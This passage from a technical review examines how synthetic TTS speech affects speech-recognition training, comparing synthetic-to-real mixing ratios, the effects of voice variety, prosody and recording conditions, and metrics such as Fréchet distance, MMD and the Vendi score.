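| 10 | Not reported | 19.91% | – |
| 25 | 22.11% | 16.77% | 5.34 points |
| 54 | 22.09% | 20.32% | 1.77 points |

In the last two rows, 25 and 54 hours of synthetic speech worked equally well without real speech, so the extra 29 hours did no harm on their own. But with the real hour included, those extra hours raised WER by 3.55 points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the extra synthetic speech weakened the influence of the real speech, whose share fell from 3.8% to 1.8%.

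We would expect this from the mixed loss, but each condition was trained only once. When the researchers chose 25 synthetic hours in six ways, with no real speech, WER ranged from 22.11% to 25.45%. The choice of recordings alone can therefore change WER by about as much as the extra hours appeared to raise it.

Adding real speech had a larger and steadier effect. With 54 synthetic hours, WER fell from 20.32% with one real hour to 15.51% with five, 14.03% with 10, 13.03% with 25 and 12.61% with 54. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 hours. However, training on the 54 real hours alone gave 10.78%, so adding an equal amount of synthetic speech raised WER by 1.83 points.

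In Labrak and colleagues' experiment, adding the full synthetic set to the full real set lowered WER by 0.67 points. Kumar and colleagues used the same calls, TTS system and 50% synthetic share, but found the opposite effect. The two studies used different training methods, and Kumar and colleagues started from a smaller recogniser that had not been trained on telephone calls. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, as could chance, since neither study repeated the comparison.

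### A few sentences of accented speech

Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026) come closer to the single-voice case in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*. They synthesized 500 sentences in one speaker's voice for Indian English and 500 in another's for Korean English. They based each voice on ten recordings, or about 36 seconds of speech, and used a language model to adapt the pronunciations to the accent.

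One study fine-tuned a recogniser on 1 to 500 real sentences, with and without the synthetic set, and tested it on real recordings of three people per accent. The results were averaged over seven runs, which makes this one of the better-controlled studies of the balance between synthetic and real speech.

Adding the synthetic speech to three real sentences of Indian English lowered WER from 19.48% to 16.81%. It also made the result depend much less on which sentences were in the set, with the standard deviation between runs falling from 3.11 points to 0.49. Adding synthetic speech to five real sentences of Korean English lowered WER from 20.40% to 15.83%.

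The synthetic speech helped only until there were about eight real sentences of Indian English, or about 25 of Korean English. With more real sentences than that, the recogniser did better without it. Because the researchers always added 500 synthetic sentences, these still made up about 98% and 95% of the total at those points. Adding fewer might have kept helping as the number of real sentences grew.

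Training on a single synthetic voice also improved recognition of other people's speech. Training on the 500 synthetic sentences alone cut the recogniser's WER from 25.3% to 14.6% for one other speaker of Indian English and from 26.1% to 17.1% for another. Training on real speech instead cut these rates to 10.5% and 11.4%. The real training recordings appear to come from the person whose voice the researchers imitated, so a greater variety of voices probably doesn't explain why real speech was better.

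The synthetic speech had one voice, but its intonation varied because Halychanskyi and colleagues took the pitch, timing and loudness of each speech sound from real recordings of an American reader. A system that gave every sentence the same intonation might have done worse.

Synthetic speech was also most useful with the fewest real recordings in an earlier study of keyword spotters, which detect particular words. *Training Keyword Spotters with Limited and Synthesized Speech Data* (2020) reports that synthetic speech raised accuracy by 3 percentage points with five real examples per word and by 2.5 points with ten. It made no difference when there were plenty of real examples.

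### The 30% optimum in air traffic control

Park and Yang (2026), in *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, adapted Whisper to radio messages at Daytona Beach International Airport in Florida. They kept all 673 real training messages, just under 41 minutes in total, and added different amounts of synthetic speech in several voices. They tested each version on 145 other real messages.

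| Synthetic share | Synthetic messages | WER | Approximate passes through the real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 26.09% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 288 | 21.88% | 5.8 |
| 50% | 673 | 24.23% | 2.4 |
| 70% | 1,570 | 24.23% | 2.9 |

The 30% mix was the best by more than two points, but Park and Yang warn that their training schedule may be part of the reason. They trained on each mix for at most 500 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on real validation speech. If each step used 16 messages, as their settings imply for a single processor, the 30% checkpoint they kept had trained on each real message about twice as often as the others had. The 70% version couldn't have matched that, because 500 steps cover its larger training set only about 3.6 times.

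Park and Yang later repeated the comparison between real speech alone and the 30% mix, using five random seeds and a standardised procedure. The average improvement shrank from 4.21 points to 0.875, and the synthetic speech helped in only three of the five pairs of runs. A 95% confidence interval based on the spread of those pairs runs from about −0.8 to 2.6 points, so the results are compatible with no effect. Park and Yang didn't repeat the 50% and 70% mixes, and the 2.35-point disadvantage of those mixes in the original experiment could also be mostly chance.

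Although the 30% mix lowered WER in the original experiment, the recogniser got 76 of 133 full aircraft callsigns right with it, compared with 79 after training on real speech alone.

### Whether there is a general best ratio

Other studies found no decline in accuracy within the range they tested. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation*, studied dysarthria, a disorder that weakens or disrupts control of the speech muscles. Their largest addition, which they call 100%, was the same size as the real set, so the synthetic share was 50%. Average WER for the four people with severe dysarthria fell from 40.9% without synthetic speech to 29.3% at a share of 17%, and to 22.2% at 50%. The researchers tested no higher share, so the best one might be above 50%.

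Yang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 hours of synthetic Korean speech cut the character error rate from 8.48% to 6.18%, and that further additions kept helping, but less each time. They suggest that generating about as much synthetic speech as there is real speech may be enough. In *Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation* (2026), a study of speech that switches between languages, errors fell at every step as the synthetic set grew from 100 to 500 hours, but the last 100 hours reduced them by only about 2.5%.

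The best share varies widely among the studies that tested several or compared a mix with real speech alone.

| Study | Real speech | Synthetic shares tested | Share with the lowest WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 960 hours | 0%, 50%, 67%, 100% | 50% |
| Rossenbach and colleagues | 100 hours | 0%, 50%, 60%, 75% | 60% on clean speech, 50% on harder speech |
| Labrak and colleagues, replacement with echo | 54 hours, falling to 5 | 0% to 90% | 30% |
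| Kumar and colleagues | 54 hours | 0%, 50% | 0% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 1 hour | 50% to 98% | 96% |
| Park and Yang | 41 minutes | 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% | 30% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven speakers with dysarthria | 0% to 50% | 50% |

There is probably no general best ratio of synthetic to real speech. The theory predicts that synthetic speech becomes less useful as real speech becomes more plentiful, and this holds fairly well within individual experiments, such as the ones on accents and keywords. It also fits the results of Huang and colleagues, who found that synthetic shares of up to 50% worked for the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, but that up to 10% was best for in-house systems with about 150,000 hours of real speech.

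The amount of real speech doesn't predict the best share from one study to the next. Park and Yang had less than an hour and got their best results at 30%, while Li and colleagues had 960 hours and got theirs at 50%. The studies also differ in the quality of the synthetic speech, the training schedule and the recogniser's earlier training. The type of recogniser matters too. Rossenbach and colleagues found that the same synthetic speech greatly improved one type but had almost no effect on three others.

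Many of the reported differences are also too small to show which of two similar shares of synthetic speech gives lower error. Even a large difference can mislead if a few recordings cause most of the errors. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, adding synthetic speech to two real collections lowered WER on children's storytelling from 13.1% to 8.5%, but the margin of error on the 13.1% was 6.7 points. On the science-tutoring recordings, WER was 14.6% without the synthetic speech and 14.8% with it.

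### What the results imply for a single voice

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about how much speech in one voice is too much. Labrak and colleagues' synthetic speakers differed from one another more than their real speakers did, according to an automatic measure of voice similarity. Their finding that a recogniser can tolerate a 30% share of synthetic speech therefore doesn't apply to a collection with one speaker.

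The few relevant results are mixed. When about 50% of the training speech was synthetic, Li and colleagues' three expressive voices slightly lowered WER on clean speech, while Rosenberg and colleagues' single voice nearly tripled it. Both teams used the same 960 hours of real speech, but their TTS systems and recognisers differed, so the two extra voices may account for only part of the contrast. Halychanskyi and colleagues' single voices helped even when synthetic speech made up more than 95% of the total, but only because there was hardly any real speech to dilute.

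If synthetic speech in one voice differs more from real speech than synthetic speech in many voices does, it should stop helping at a smaller share of the training data. In the earlier averaging example, doubling the error in the synthetic measurements from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the share at which they stop helping from about 63% to about 16%. No published study appears to have measured this limit for speech by varying the share of one synthetic voice while keeping the real recordings the same.

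## Which missing variation matters: speaker, prosody or recording conditions

Speech in one synthetic voice lacks speaker variety, natural prosody and everyday recording conditions, so comparing one voice with many can't show which of these gaps causes the harm. Researchers have varied each factor separately, but nearly always in synthetic speech that already had many voices.

### Changing one attribute at a time

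In *An Exhaustive Evaluation of TTS- and VC-based Data Augmentation for ASR*, Ogun, Colotte and Vincent (2025) started with 50 hours of Common Voice recordings from 2,457 volunteers, selected for high scores on an automatic quality measure. The Common Voice test recordings were much noisier than these. The researchers added 50 hours of synthetic speech, changed one attribute of it at a time, and trained a small recogniser from scratch on each mix. Their TTS systems could use different speaker embeddings to control different attributes, so the researchers could combine one person's voice with another's timing or pitch.

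Each row of the table compares two mixes that differ mainly in the named attribute. Without synthetic speech, WER was 46.30% on Common Voice and 21.18% on clean LibriSpeech audiobooks.

| Change to the synthetic speech | Common Voice, before | Common Voice, after | LibriSpeech, before | LibriSpeech, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences, chosen at random | 43.44% | 42.79% | 20.32% | 18.70% |
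| New sentences, chosen to match the usual mix of sounds | 42.79% | 41.52% | 18.70% | 17.90% |
| Voices of people not in the real recordings | 42.79% | 42.02% | 18.70% | 18.40% |
| Another speaker's timing | 43.44% | 42.95% | 20.32% | 20.46% |
| Another speaker's pitch | 44.59% | 44.14% | 22.41% | 22.80% |
| Background noise, half of the time | 43.44% | 41.20% | 20.32% | 19.88% |
| Noise and echo, each half of the time | 43.44% | 40.56% | 20.32% | 21.42% |

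Adding noise and echo together helped most on Common Voice but raised the error rate on LibriSpeech, which is much cleaner. Adding recording conditions therefore helps mainly when the test speech has similar ones. New sentences helped on both collections, while timing and pitch made little difference.

Borrowed pitch did slightly better on Common Voice than the original speaker's pitch, but the result is hard to interpret because only one of the TTS systems could control pitch separately, and its speech was less useful for training than a simpler system's. Ogun and colleagues therefore left pitch out of their final mix. They suggest that the 2,457 real speakers already provided enough variety in pitch, but a developer with recordings of only a few people wouldn't have that variety.

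They also tried converting the real recordings into other voices. Adding 50 hours of converted speech gave a WER of 46.97%, slightly worse than adding nothing. They suspect this is because conversion adds no new sentences. But TTS copies of the same sentences in the same voices lowered WER to 43.44%, so flaws in the conversion may also have contributed.

Finally, they combined the changes that had helped and added up to 400 hours of the resulting speech to the 50 real hours. They also fine-tuned wav2vec2, a larger network already pretrained on 100,000 hours of unlabelled speech. Its WER fell by 11% on Common Voice, from 41.41% to 36.98%, and by 35% on clean LibriSpeech, from 19.07% to 12.41%. The paper's abstract attributes the 11% and 35% reductions to the small recogniser, but they match the results for wav2vec2.

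Much of this improvement came from new sentences. When Ogun and colleagues generated 400 hours of synthetic speech from the sentences in the real recordings and kept the other changes, WER was 41.32% on Common Voice and 15.91% on LibriSpeech. New sentences accounted for nearly all of the gain on Common Voice and about half of it on LibriSpeech. With 200 hours of synthetic speech, they accounted for only about half of the gain on Common Voice.

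### How much timing matters

Timing mattered far more when researchers at RWTH Aachen University trained a recogniser on synthetic speech alone. For *On the Relevance of Phoneme Duration Variability of Synthesized Training Data* (2023), they synthesised 100 hours of LibriSpeech sentences in randomly assigned voices. Their TTS system normally predicted how long each speech sound should last, but they could replace its predictions with the durations in the original human recordings. The voices were equally varied either way, so the comparison mainly tested timing.

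| Training speech | WER, clean speech | WER, harder speech |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Synthetic, predicted durations | 15.3% | 39.4% |
| Synthetic, all durations 10% longer | 15.7% | 39.2% |
| Synthetic, durations varied at random | 13.5% | 36.4% |
| Synthetic, real durations | 11.2% | 33.1% |

Using real durations closed more than half of the gap between synthetic and real speech on the clean test and about a third of it on the harder test. The predicted durations had made the speech 8–9% too short overall. Lengthening every sound by 10% corrected the total length but barely changed WER, so the main problem was too little variation in duration rather than a wrong average.

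The random variation came from a simple rule. The software gives each speech sound a number *a*, which equals the previous sound's number plus a small random step, and then multiplies the sound's duration by

1 + *a* − (average of *a* over the sentence)

It keeps this factor between 0.9 and 1.2. Each value builds on the last, so neighbouring sounds stretch by similar amounts and the voice speeds up and slows down gradually. This produced almost half of the improvement that real durations did, without any information about how a person had read the sentence. The rest presumably depends on putting pauses and long syllables in the right places.

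Timing mattered less once real speech was in the training data. The researchers added synthetic versions of new sentences to 100 hours of real recordings and used a separate language model to help choose the words. With predicted durations, the WER was 3.6% on clean speech and 11.8% on harder speech. With a mild version of the random variation, it was 3.4% and 11.4%. They report only one result per setting, so the differences could be due to chance.

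### Why some recognisers suffer more than others

The same synthetic speech can harm some types of recogniser much more than others. Hilmes, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2024) tested three types in *On the Effect of Purely Synthetic Training Data*.

The oldest of the three types of speech recognizer, a Gaussian mixture system, treats each speech sound as a short chain of states and compares every slice of audio with stored statistics for each state. A hybrid system keeps the chain of states but uses a neural network to score the slices. In an encoder–decoder such as Whisper, one network turns the audio into numbers and another produces the transcript from them. Both networks learn from the same pairs of recordings and transcripts.

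The table gives WER on the harder LibriSpeech development recordings.

| Training speech | Gaussian mixture | Hybrid | Encoder–decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 28.0% | 15.5% | 20.3% |
| Synthetic, predicted durations | 32.2% | 26.2% | 37.6% |
| Synthetic, real durations | 32.2% | 26.8% | 31.8% |
| Synthetic, predicted durations, new sentences | 32.9% | 26.9% | 43.8% |

Switching from real to synthetic speech raised WER by 15% for the Gaussian mixture system, 69% for the hybrid and 85% for the encoder–decoder, so the hybrid was not much more robust than the encoder–decoder. The difference between them grew when the TTS system read sentences outside its training data, which added 6.2 points to the encoder–decoder's WER but only 0.7 to the hybrid's.

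Timing is probably part of the reason. In the two older designs, a state can repeat for as many slices as a sound lasts, so unnatural durations don't matter much. An encoder–decoder has to learn from examples how the audio lines up with the text, and it was the only type that clearly benefited from real durations. It also learns spelling and word order from those examples, so if the TTS system mispronounces or slurs a word, the model learns a false link between sound and spelling.

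The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the older systems used a separate language model trained on real text and the encoder–decoder did not. A language model can correct an unlikely word even when the audio matches it, which may explain some of the older systems' robustness.

The synthetic speech had other flaws besides poor timing. Doubling the width of the TTS network's layers cut the encoder–decoder's WER from 37.6% to 30.5%, slightly more than real durations did. The vocoder did almost no harm. When the researchers turned real recordings into spectrograms and back into sound with a crude vocoder, the encoder–decoder had a WER of 20.1%, compared with 20.3% for the originals.

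### Varied voices in a silent room

In the banking-call experiments, the synthetic voices differed from one another more than the real ones did. Labrak and colleagues computed a speaker embedding for every recording and measured the cosine distance between pairs, which is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones. The most common distance was about 0.88 for synthetic speech and 0.68 for the real calls. Some of that difference may come from the telephone line, which removes detail that helps distinguish voices, but the synthetic speech didn't lack speaker variety.

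It did lack the sound of a real call. To add echo, the researchers used room impulse responses (RIRs), which are measurements of how a room answers a very short sound. If *x*(*t*) is the clean speech at time *t* and *h*(*k*) is the strength of the sound that arrives after a delay *k*, the speech with echo is

*y*(*t*) = Σ *h*(*k*) × *x*(*t* − *k*)

so each moment of the result contains fading copies of what came before. They then added growing amounts of synthetic speech, with and without echo, to all 54 hours of real calls.

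| Part of the synthetic set added | WER, unprocessed | WER, echo added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.68% | 8.68% |
| 10% | 8.73% | 8.43% |
| 25% | 8.88% | 8.28% |
| 50% | 8.62% | 8.54% |
| 75% | 8.56% | 8.23% |
| 100% | 8.74% | 8.01% |

Adding unprocessed synthetic speech made almost no difference, whatever the amount. When the synthetic speech had echo, all five mixes did better than real speech alone, by 0.38 points on average. Any single difference could be chance, but a real benefit is likely because all five mixes improved.

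The echo helped even though it made the synthetic speech sound much worse. On an automatic measure of naturalness with a maximum of five, the real calls scored 2.08, the unprocessed synthetic speech 4.36 and the version with echo 1.34.

Labrak and colleagues also altered the pitch and speed of the synthetic speech, which they mixed with an equal amount of real speech. Raising the pitch by two semitones lowered WER from 9.38% to 9.15% without echo and from 9.06% to 8.66% with echo. Speeding up the speech by 20% raised WER to 9.53% without echo and lowered it to 8.79% with echo. These changes could be due to chance, because WER for the unaltered mix appears to vary by 0.25 to 0.7 points between runs. In their conclusion, the researchers credit the alterations for their best result, 8.01%, but that result came from echo alone.

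Even if these alterations clearly helped, we would learn little about the effect of flat prosody. Raising every recording by two semitones multiplies all its pitches by about 1.12, so a monotonous sentence stays monotonous at a higher pitch. Changing the speed uniformly likewise leaves the rhythm as even as before.

The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that clean sound was a problem even when voices varied, but it doesn't rule out a problem with prosody. Every voice prompt included the same request for clear, natural articulation, so the many speakers may have shared one manner of speaking. The recogniser's speech encoder also stayed frozen, which limited how much any synthetic speech could change how it processed sound.

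### When prosody carries the answer

A recogniser can work without much of the prosody, but other systems need it. A model that adds punctuation to transcripts, for example, can use intonation to detect where a sentence ends or whether it is a question.

In *Replacing Human Audio with Synthetic Audio for On-device Unspoken Punctuation Prediction*, Google researchers gave a punctuation prediction model the words and five pitch statistics for each word: the average, spread, maximum, minimum and range. They trained it on human audiobook recordings or on synthetic versions of them, and always tested it on human speech. Both missing and unnecessary punctuation marks lower the F1 score, and all results are averages of three runs.

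| Training audio | Punctuation accuracy | F1, commas | F1, question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, text only | 76.35% | 51.40 | 72.62 |
| Human | 81.56% | 59.76 | 72.87 |
| Synthetic, one voice per sentence | 81.37% | 57.25 | 73.40 |
| Synthetic, two voices per sentence | 86.15% | 56.22 | 76.04 |

The model trained on two synthetic voices per sentence had higher accuracy than the model trained on human recordings, but it had twice as many recordings to learn from. With equal amounts, the two kinds of speech did about equally well. The two-voice model also had a lower F1 for commas, which could mean that it added more commas in both right and wrong places. The researchers suspected that a later version added too many commas, as it had an accuracy of 91.02% but an F1 for commas of only 41.04.

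Synthetic speech may work well here because the text given to a TTS system includes punctuation, so even a system that averages prosody can keep the intonation that goes with it.

Emotion is different because the same words can be spoken angrily or sadly. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one version of an emotion classifier on human recordings and another on synthetic speech, then tested both versions on both kinds of speech. The IEMOCAP recordings cover four emotions, and TESS has the same text read in seven.

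| Training speech | Human, IEMOCAP | Human, TESS | Synthetic, IEMOCAP | Synthetic, TESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 71.28% | 99.64% | 49.58% | 15.31% |
| Synthetic | 55.67% | 15.00% | 89.20% | 91.84% |

On the human recordings in TESS, the classifier trained on synthetic speech did about as well as random guessing. It recognised every neutral recording and almost none of the others. The synthetic training set had only about 4,000 clips, compared with 40,000 in the human one, but a shortage of examples can't easily explain why the classifier did so well on new synthetic speech.

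Flat delivery doesn't fully explain this either. Four listeners had removed the synthetic clips whose emotion wasn't clear, so the remaining clips sounded expressive to people. The classifier seems to have learned cues that go with emotion in synthetic speech but not in human speech.

To find which stage of synthesis caused the mismatch, Ge and colleagues tested an emotion classifier on TESS recordings partly resynthesised with CosyVoice 2. Accuracy was 83.93% on the original recordings and 82.43% after the vocoder rebuilt them from their own spectrograms. It was 84.07% when the system generated the spectrograms from the original recordings' discrete codes. When the system predicted the codes from text, accuracy fell to 34.57%, even with the original recording as a guide to the voice. Most of the loss therefore came from predicting the codes, the stage that determines how the sentence is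 spoken.

### Detecting the end of a turn

A voice assistant has to tell whether a person who pauses has finished or is still thinking. People signal the difference partly through pitch and timing. Synthetic speech is a poor source of examples, because audio generated from written dialogue has gaps between speakers but hardly any hesitation within a turn.

*Speculative End-Turn Detector for Efficient Speech Chatbot Assistant* (Ok, Yoo and Lee, 2025) describes how the researchers had to add hesitation to synthetic speech. They lengthened tiny breaks into pauses averaging 0.7 seconds, with many short pauses and a few long ones, and in another version inserted "um" or "uh" before a pause. These edits add silence but not necessarily the intonation that leads up to it. Daily's *Smart Turn v2* reports that the developers of Smart Turn, an open-source detector, found few TTS systems that could end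 an unfinished sentence with the right intonation or pronounce filler words naturally.

A later version of the detector suggests that this matters. Smart Turn had relied heavily on synthetic speech until its developers added human recordings in English and Spanish. Daily's *Improved accuracy in Smart Turn v3.1* reports that accuracy rose from 88.3% to 94.7% in English and from 86.7% to 90.1% in Spanish, and stayed about the same in the other 21 languages. The developers also changed how they compressed the model, but that should have affected every language. However, the new test set came from the same data release as the new training recordings, which probably favoured the new version.

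*The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training* (Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. The researchers trained one detector on 10,000 turns from real customer-service calls and another on 10,000 single utterances addressed to a machine, some of them synthetic. On an independent collection of conversations, the first detector interrupted the speaker in 6.6% of turns and the second in 44.7%. The single utterances also had fewer pauses and came from several languages, so the researchers can't say how much of the gap was due to synthesis.

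Some of the hesitation missing from synthetic speech was never in the script, so a more expressive voice wouldn't supply it. *TurnTurk-GPT* (2026) describes models that predict turn ends in Turkish from text alone. The model trained only on synthetic dialogue was the weakest of the trained models, probably because every synthetic turn was a short, complete sentence.

A model that learns to transcribe can also learn prosody. Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026), in *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know*, gave a turn-end detector 41 measurements of pitch, loudness, timing and related features. They evaluated it by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a moment at the end of a turn above one that isn't. The measurements raised AUC by 0.092 when the detector otherwise had only a spectrogram, but by just 0.006 when it had the output of a speech recogniser's encoder, because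 that output already carried nearly all the useful prosody. It is unknown whether this would hold for an encoder trained on flat speech.

### Separating flat prosody from a single voice

For transcription, the evidence suggests that missing variation in wording and recording conditions matters most when the real training set already has many speakers, and that missing variation in timing matters most when the training speech is entirely synthetic. There is little evidence that flat pitch does harm, mainly because nobody has tested it where it should matter most. Unnatural prosody is a more direct problem for emotion and turn-taking, where the correct answer depends partly on how a person speaks. Punctuation seems to be an exception because the text guides the intonation.

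None of these experiments separates the effect of flat prosody from the effect of using a single speaker. That would take at least four training sets with the same sentences and recording conditions, pairing one voice and many voices with both flat and varied prosody. Researchers would then train a recogniser on each set and test it on real people's speech. They would also have to repeat the single-voice conditions with different speakers, since some voices are better training material than others.

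All four sets are necessary because the two kinds of variation may interact. In one test by Hilmes and colleagues, synthetic speech copied the timing of real recordings. Pairing that timing with the original speaker's voice instead of a random one lowered the encoder–decoder's WER on harder speech from 31.2% to 27.8%. A simpler kind of speaker embedding gave almost no benefit, and the researchers suspect that the TTS system had overfitted to the more elaborate embeddings. But if people's voices and timing are correlated, varying them independently won't reproduce natural speech.

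Existing studies cover parts of this design. Casanova and colleagues trained recognisers on one real person's speech, and these did badly despite the human prosody, so a single voice can be poor training material even without flat synthetic intonation. Halychanskyi and colleagues copied human intonation onto a single synthetic voice, but didn't make a flat version for comparison. Hodari and colleagues produced both flatter and more varied intonation in one woman's voice, but they played the results to listeners and didn't train a recogniser on them.

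## How the gap between synthetic and real speech is measured

Researchers measure the gap by comparing synthetic recordings with real ones, or by examining the mistakes of a model trained on synthetic speech. Comparing recordings takes fewer resources and can show which kind of variation is missing, but training a model measures the harm directly.

### One property at a time

Pitch, loudness and speaking rate are single numbers, so their real and synthetic values are easy to compare. The usual measure is the 2-Wasserstein distance. Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2024), in *TTSDS*, compute it by sorting *n* real values *x* and *n* synthetic values *y* from lowest to highest, pairing them in that order, and taking the root mean squared difference:

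distance = √((1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²)

Suppose four real sentences have average pitches of 100, 150, 200 and 250 Hz, and four synthetic ones have 170, 175, 175 and 180 Hz. Both sets average 175 Hz, so comparing the averages would show no difference. But the paired values differ by 70, 25, 25 and 70 Hz, which gives a distance of about 53 Hz.

The distance alone doesn't show whether synthetic speech differs from real speech in its average or its spread. Synthetic sentences at 153, 203, 253 and 303 Hz are also 53 Hz away from the real ones, although they have the same spread and only their average is wrong. Developers therefore need the averages and standard deviations as well. In the original example, the standard deviations are about 56 Hz for real speech and 3.5 Hz for synthetic speech.

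The distance also depends on which value is compared. If that value is each sentence's average pitch, four completely monotone sentences at 100, 150, 200 and 250 Hz would have a distance of zero from real sentences with the same averages. To detect flat intonation, a developer could instead compare how much the pitch varies within each sentence.

Such distances can leave out a lot, as an early attempt to apply them to training data shows. In *Evaluating and reducing the distance between synthetic and real speech distributions*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2022) trained a version of the TTS system FastSpeech 2 on half of the sentences from 684 audiobook readers, then synthesised 10 hours of speech from the other half. They compared the synthetic speech with the real recordings on speaker, prosody and recording conditions, scaling each property so that the distances were comparable.

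They then tried to reduce the distances. For each sentence, they drew values for pitch, loudness, speaking rate and other properties from a model of that reader's usual range and gave them to the TTS system. Finally, they added noise and simulated echo to its output.

| Property | Distance, original system | Distance, all changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Loudness | 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Speaking rate | 0.21 | 0.15 |
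| Echo | 1.58 | 0.05 |
| Background noise | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Differences between speakers | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Variation within each speaker | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The distances for pitch, loudness and echo almost disappeared, but the WER ratio fell only from 3.66 to 3.31. A recogniser trained on the improved speech still had a WER of 44.0% on real speech, compared with 13.3% for one trained on real recordings. Noise and echo produced most of the improvement, taking the ratio from 3.55 to 3.31. When Minixhofer and colleagues used the true values from the matching real recordings, the ratio was still 3.24, so better guesses at these properties could not have helped much more, and most of the gap came from something that sentence-level statistics don't capture.

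### Comparing whole recordings

To compare more than one property at once, researchers use embeddings. A speaker embedding is one kind, but a network trained on speech in general can produce a list of numbers that also reflects sounds, delivery and recording conditions. The Fréchet distance treats the real and synthetic embeddings as two bell-shaped clouds of points and compares their centres and shapes:

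*d*² = ‖μ_real − μ_syn‖² + tr(Σ_real + Σ_syn − 2(Σ_real^½ Σ_syn Σ_real^½)^½)

μ is the average embedding, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which shows how much each number in the embedding varies and which numbers vary together. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the embedding has only one number, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For the pitch example, this gives a distance of about 52 Hz, close to the earlier 53.

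In *Understanding Frechet Speech Distance for Synthetic Speech Quality Evaluation*, Kim, Agarwal and Cerina (2026) compared two TTS systems that clone many voices with two that have a single voice. Thirty-two listeners rated how natural the systems sounded, out of five. The researchers also fine-tuned the smallest version of Whisper on synthetic copies of 100 hours of LibriSpeech and tested it on real recordings. They took the embeddings from WavLM, a network pretrained on 94,000 hours of speech.

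| Training speech | Voices | Naturalness | Fréchet distance | WER, clean real speech | WER, harder real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Many | 4.52 | 0.16 | 6.51% | 17.83% |
| XTTS | Many | 4.16 | 1.06 | 7.81% | 20.01% |
| YourTTS | Many | 3.75 | 1.90 | 8.59% | 21.51% |
| VITS | One | 4.25 | 2.44 | 9.03% | 23.51% |
| Tacotron 2 | One | 3.63 | 2.58 | 9.84% | 24.85% |

Listeners rated the single-voice VITS about as natural as XTTS and more natural than YourTTS, but it was worse training material than either. Ranking all four systems by Fréchet distance gave the same order as ranking them by Whisper's word error rate (WER) on clean speech after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on VITS speech barely improved Whisper's original WER of 9.19% on the clean recordings, and all four synthetic sets raised its WER on the harder recordings above the original 18.38%.

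This result gives some support to the Fréchet distance, but it covers only four systems and depends on which network produces the embeddings. With embeddings from two similar networks, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, Tacotron 2 was slightly closer to real speech than VITS. Embeddings from Whisper and from a speaker-recognition network didn't respond consistently when Kim and colleagues added noise to real speech. None of the embeddings passed a test for the normal distribution that the formula assumes.

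The distance also means little on its own, because its scale depends on the network used. Real test speech had a distance of 0.16 from the real reference set with WavLM and 20,407 with the speaker-recognition network. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) explains that the estimate is generally too high when there are few clips. A developer should therefore compare sets of equal size and report the distance between two sets of real speech. In Kim and colleagues' tests on LibriSpeech, the distance settled after about three hours of randomly chosen recordings but rose sharply when only a few speakers were left.

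The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the assumption of a bell shape. It uses a similarity function, or kernel, which is often

*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖² / 2σ²)

Two identical embeddings have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. The discrepancy is the average similarity within each set minus twice the average similarity between them:

MMD² = E *k*(real, real′) + E *k*(syn, syn′) − 2 E *k*(real, syn)

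For the pitch example with σ = 50 Hz, this is 0.350 + 0.993 − 2 × 0.603, or about 0.14. The synthetic pitches resemble each other far more than the real ones do, which raises the total. But with σ = 500 Hz, every pitch counts as nearly identical to every other, and the estimate is −0.004. A true MMD² can't be negative, but the standard unbiased estimate can be when the sample is small. The choice of σ can thus hide a large difference in variety. *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (2025) describes the common solution of basing σ on the median distance between embeddings.

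A third approach is to train a classifier to tell real recordings from synthetic ones and test it on recordings it wasn't trained on. Lopez-Paz and Oquab developed this idea in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). If the two sets come from the same distribution, the classifier should do no better than chance, which is 50% for sets of equal size. Accuracy well above chance shows that the sets differ, and *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) notes that this measure is easy to interpret.

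However, the accuracy doesn't show whether the difference matters. In the pitch example, a classifier that labels everything between 160 and 190 Hz as synthetic gets all eight sentences right. It could do just as well by detecting a missing background hum or a fixed length of silence at the start of every file. If all the synthetic speech has one voice, the classifier only has to recognise the speaker, and it could separate ten thousand recordings of one real person from other people's speech in the same way. If it reaches 100% accuracy on two TTS systems, the accuracy also can't show which one is closer to real speech.

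### Measuring variety without a reference

The Vendi score measures how varied a collection is, without comparing it to real speech. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a table *K* of the similarity between every pair of the *n* items, where each item has a similarity of 1 with itself. They divide the table by *n*, find its eigenvalues λ, and compute

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

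The eigenvalues add up to 1 and show how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is an effective number of different items. It is 1 if all *n* items are identical, because one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, and it is *n* if the items have nothing in common, because every eigenvalue is 1/*n*.

One property of the score makes it easy to work out how a single synthetic voice affects a collection. Suppose 100 people each contribute an equal share of the real speech, and every voice, real or synthetic, is completely different from the others.

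| Synthetic share | Vendi score, one synthetic voice | Vendi score, 100 synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
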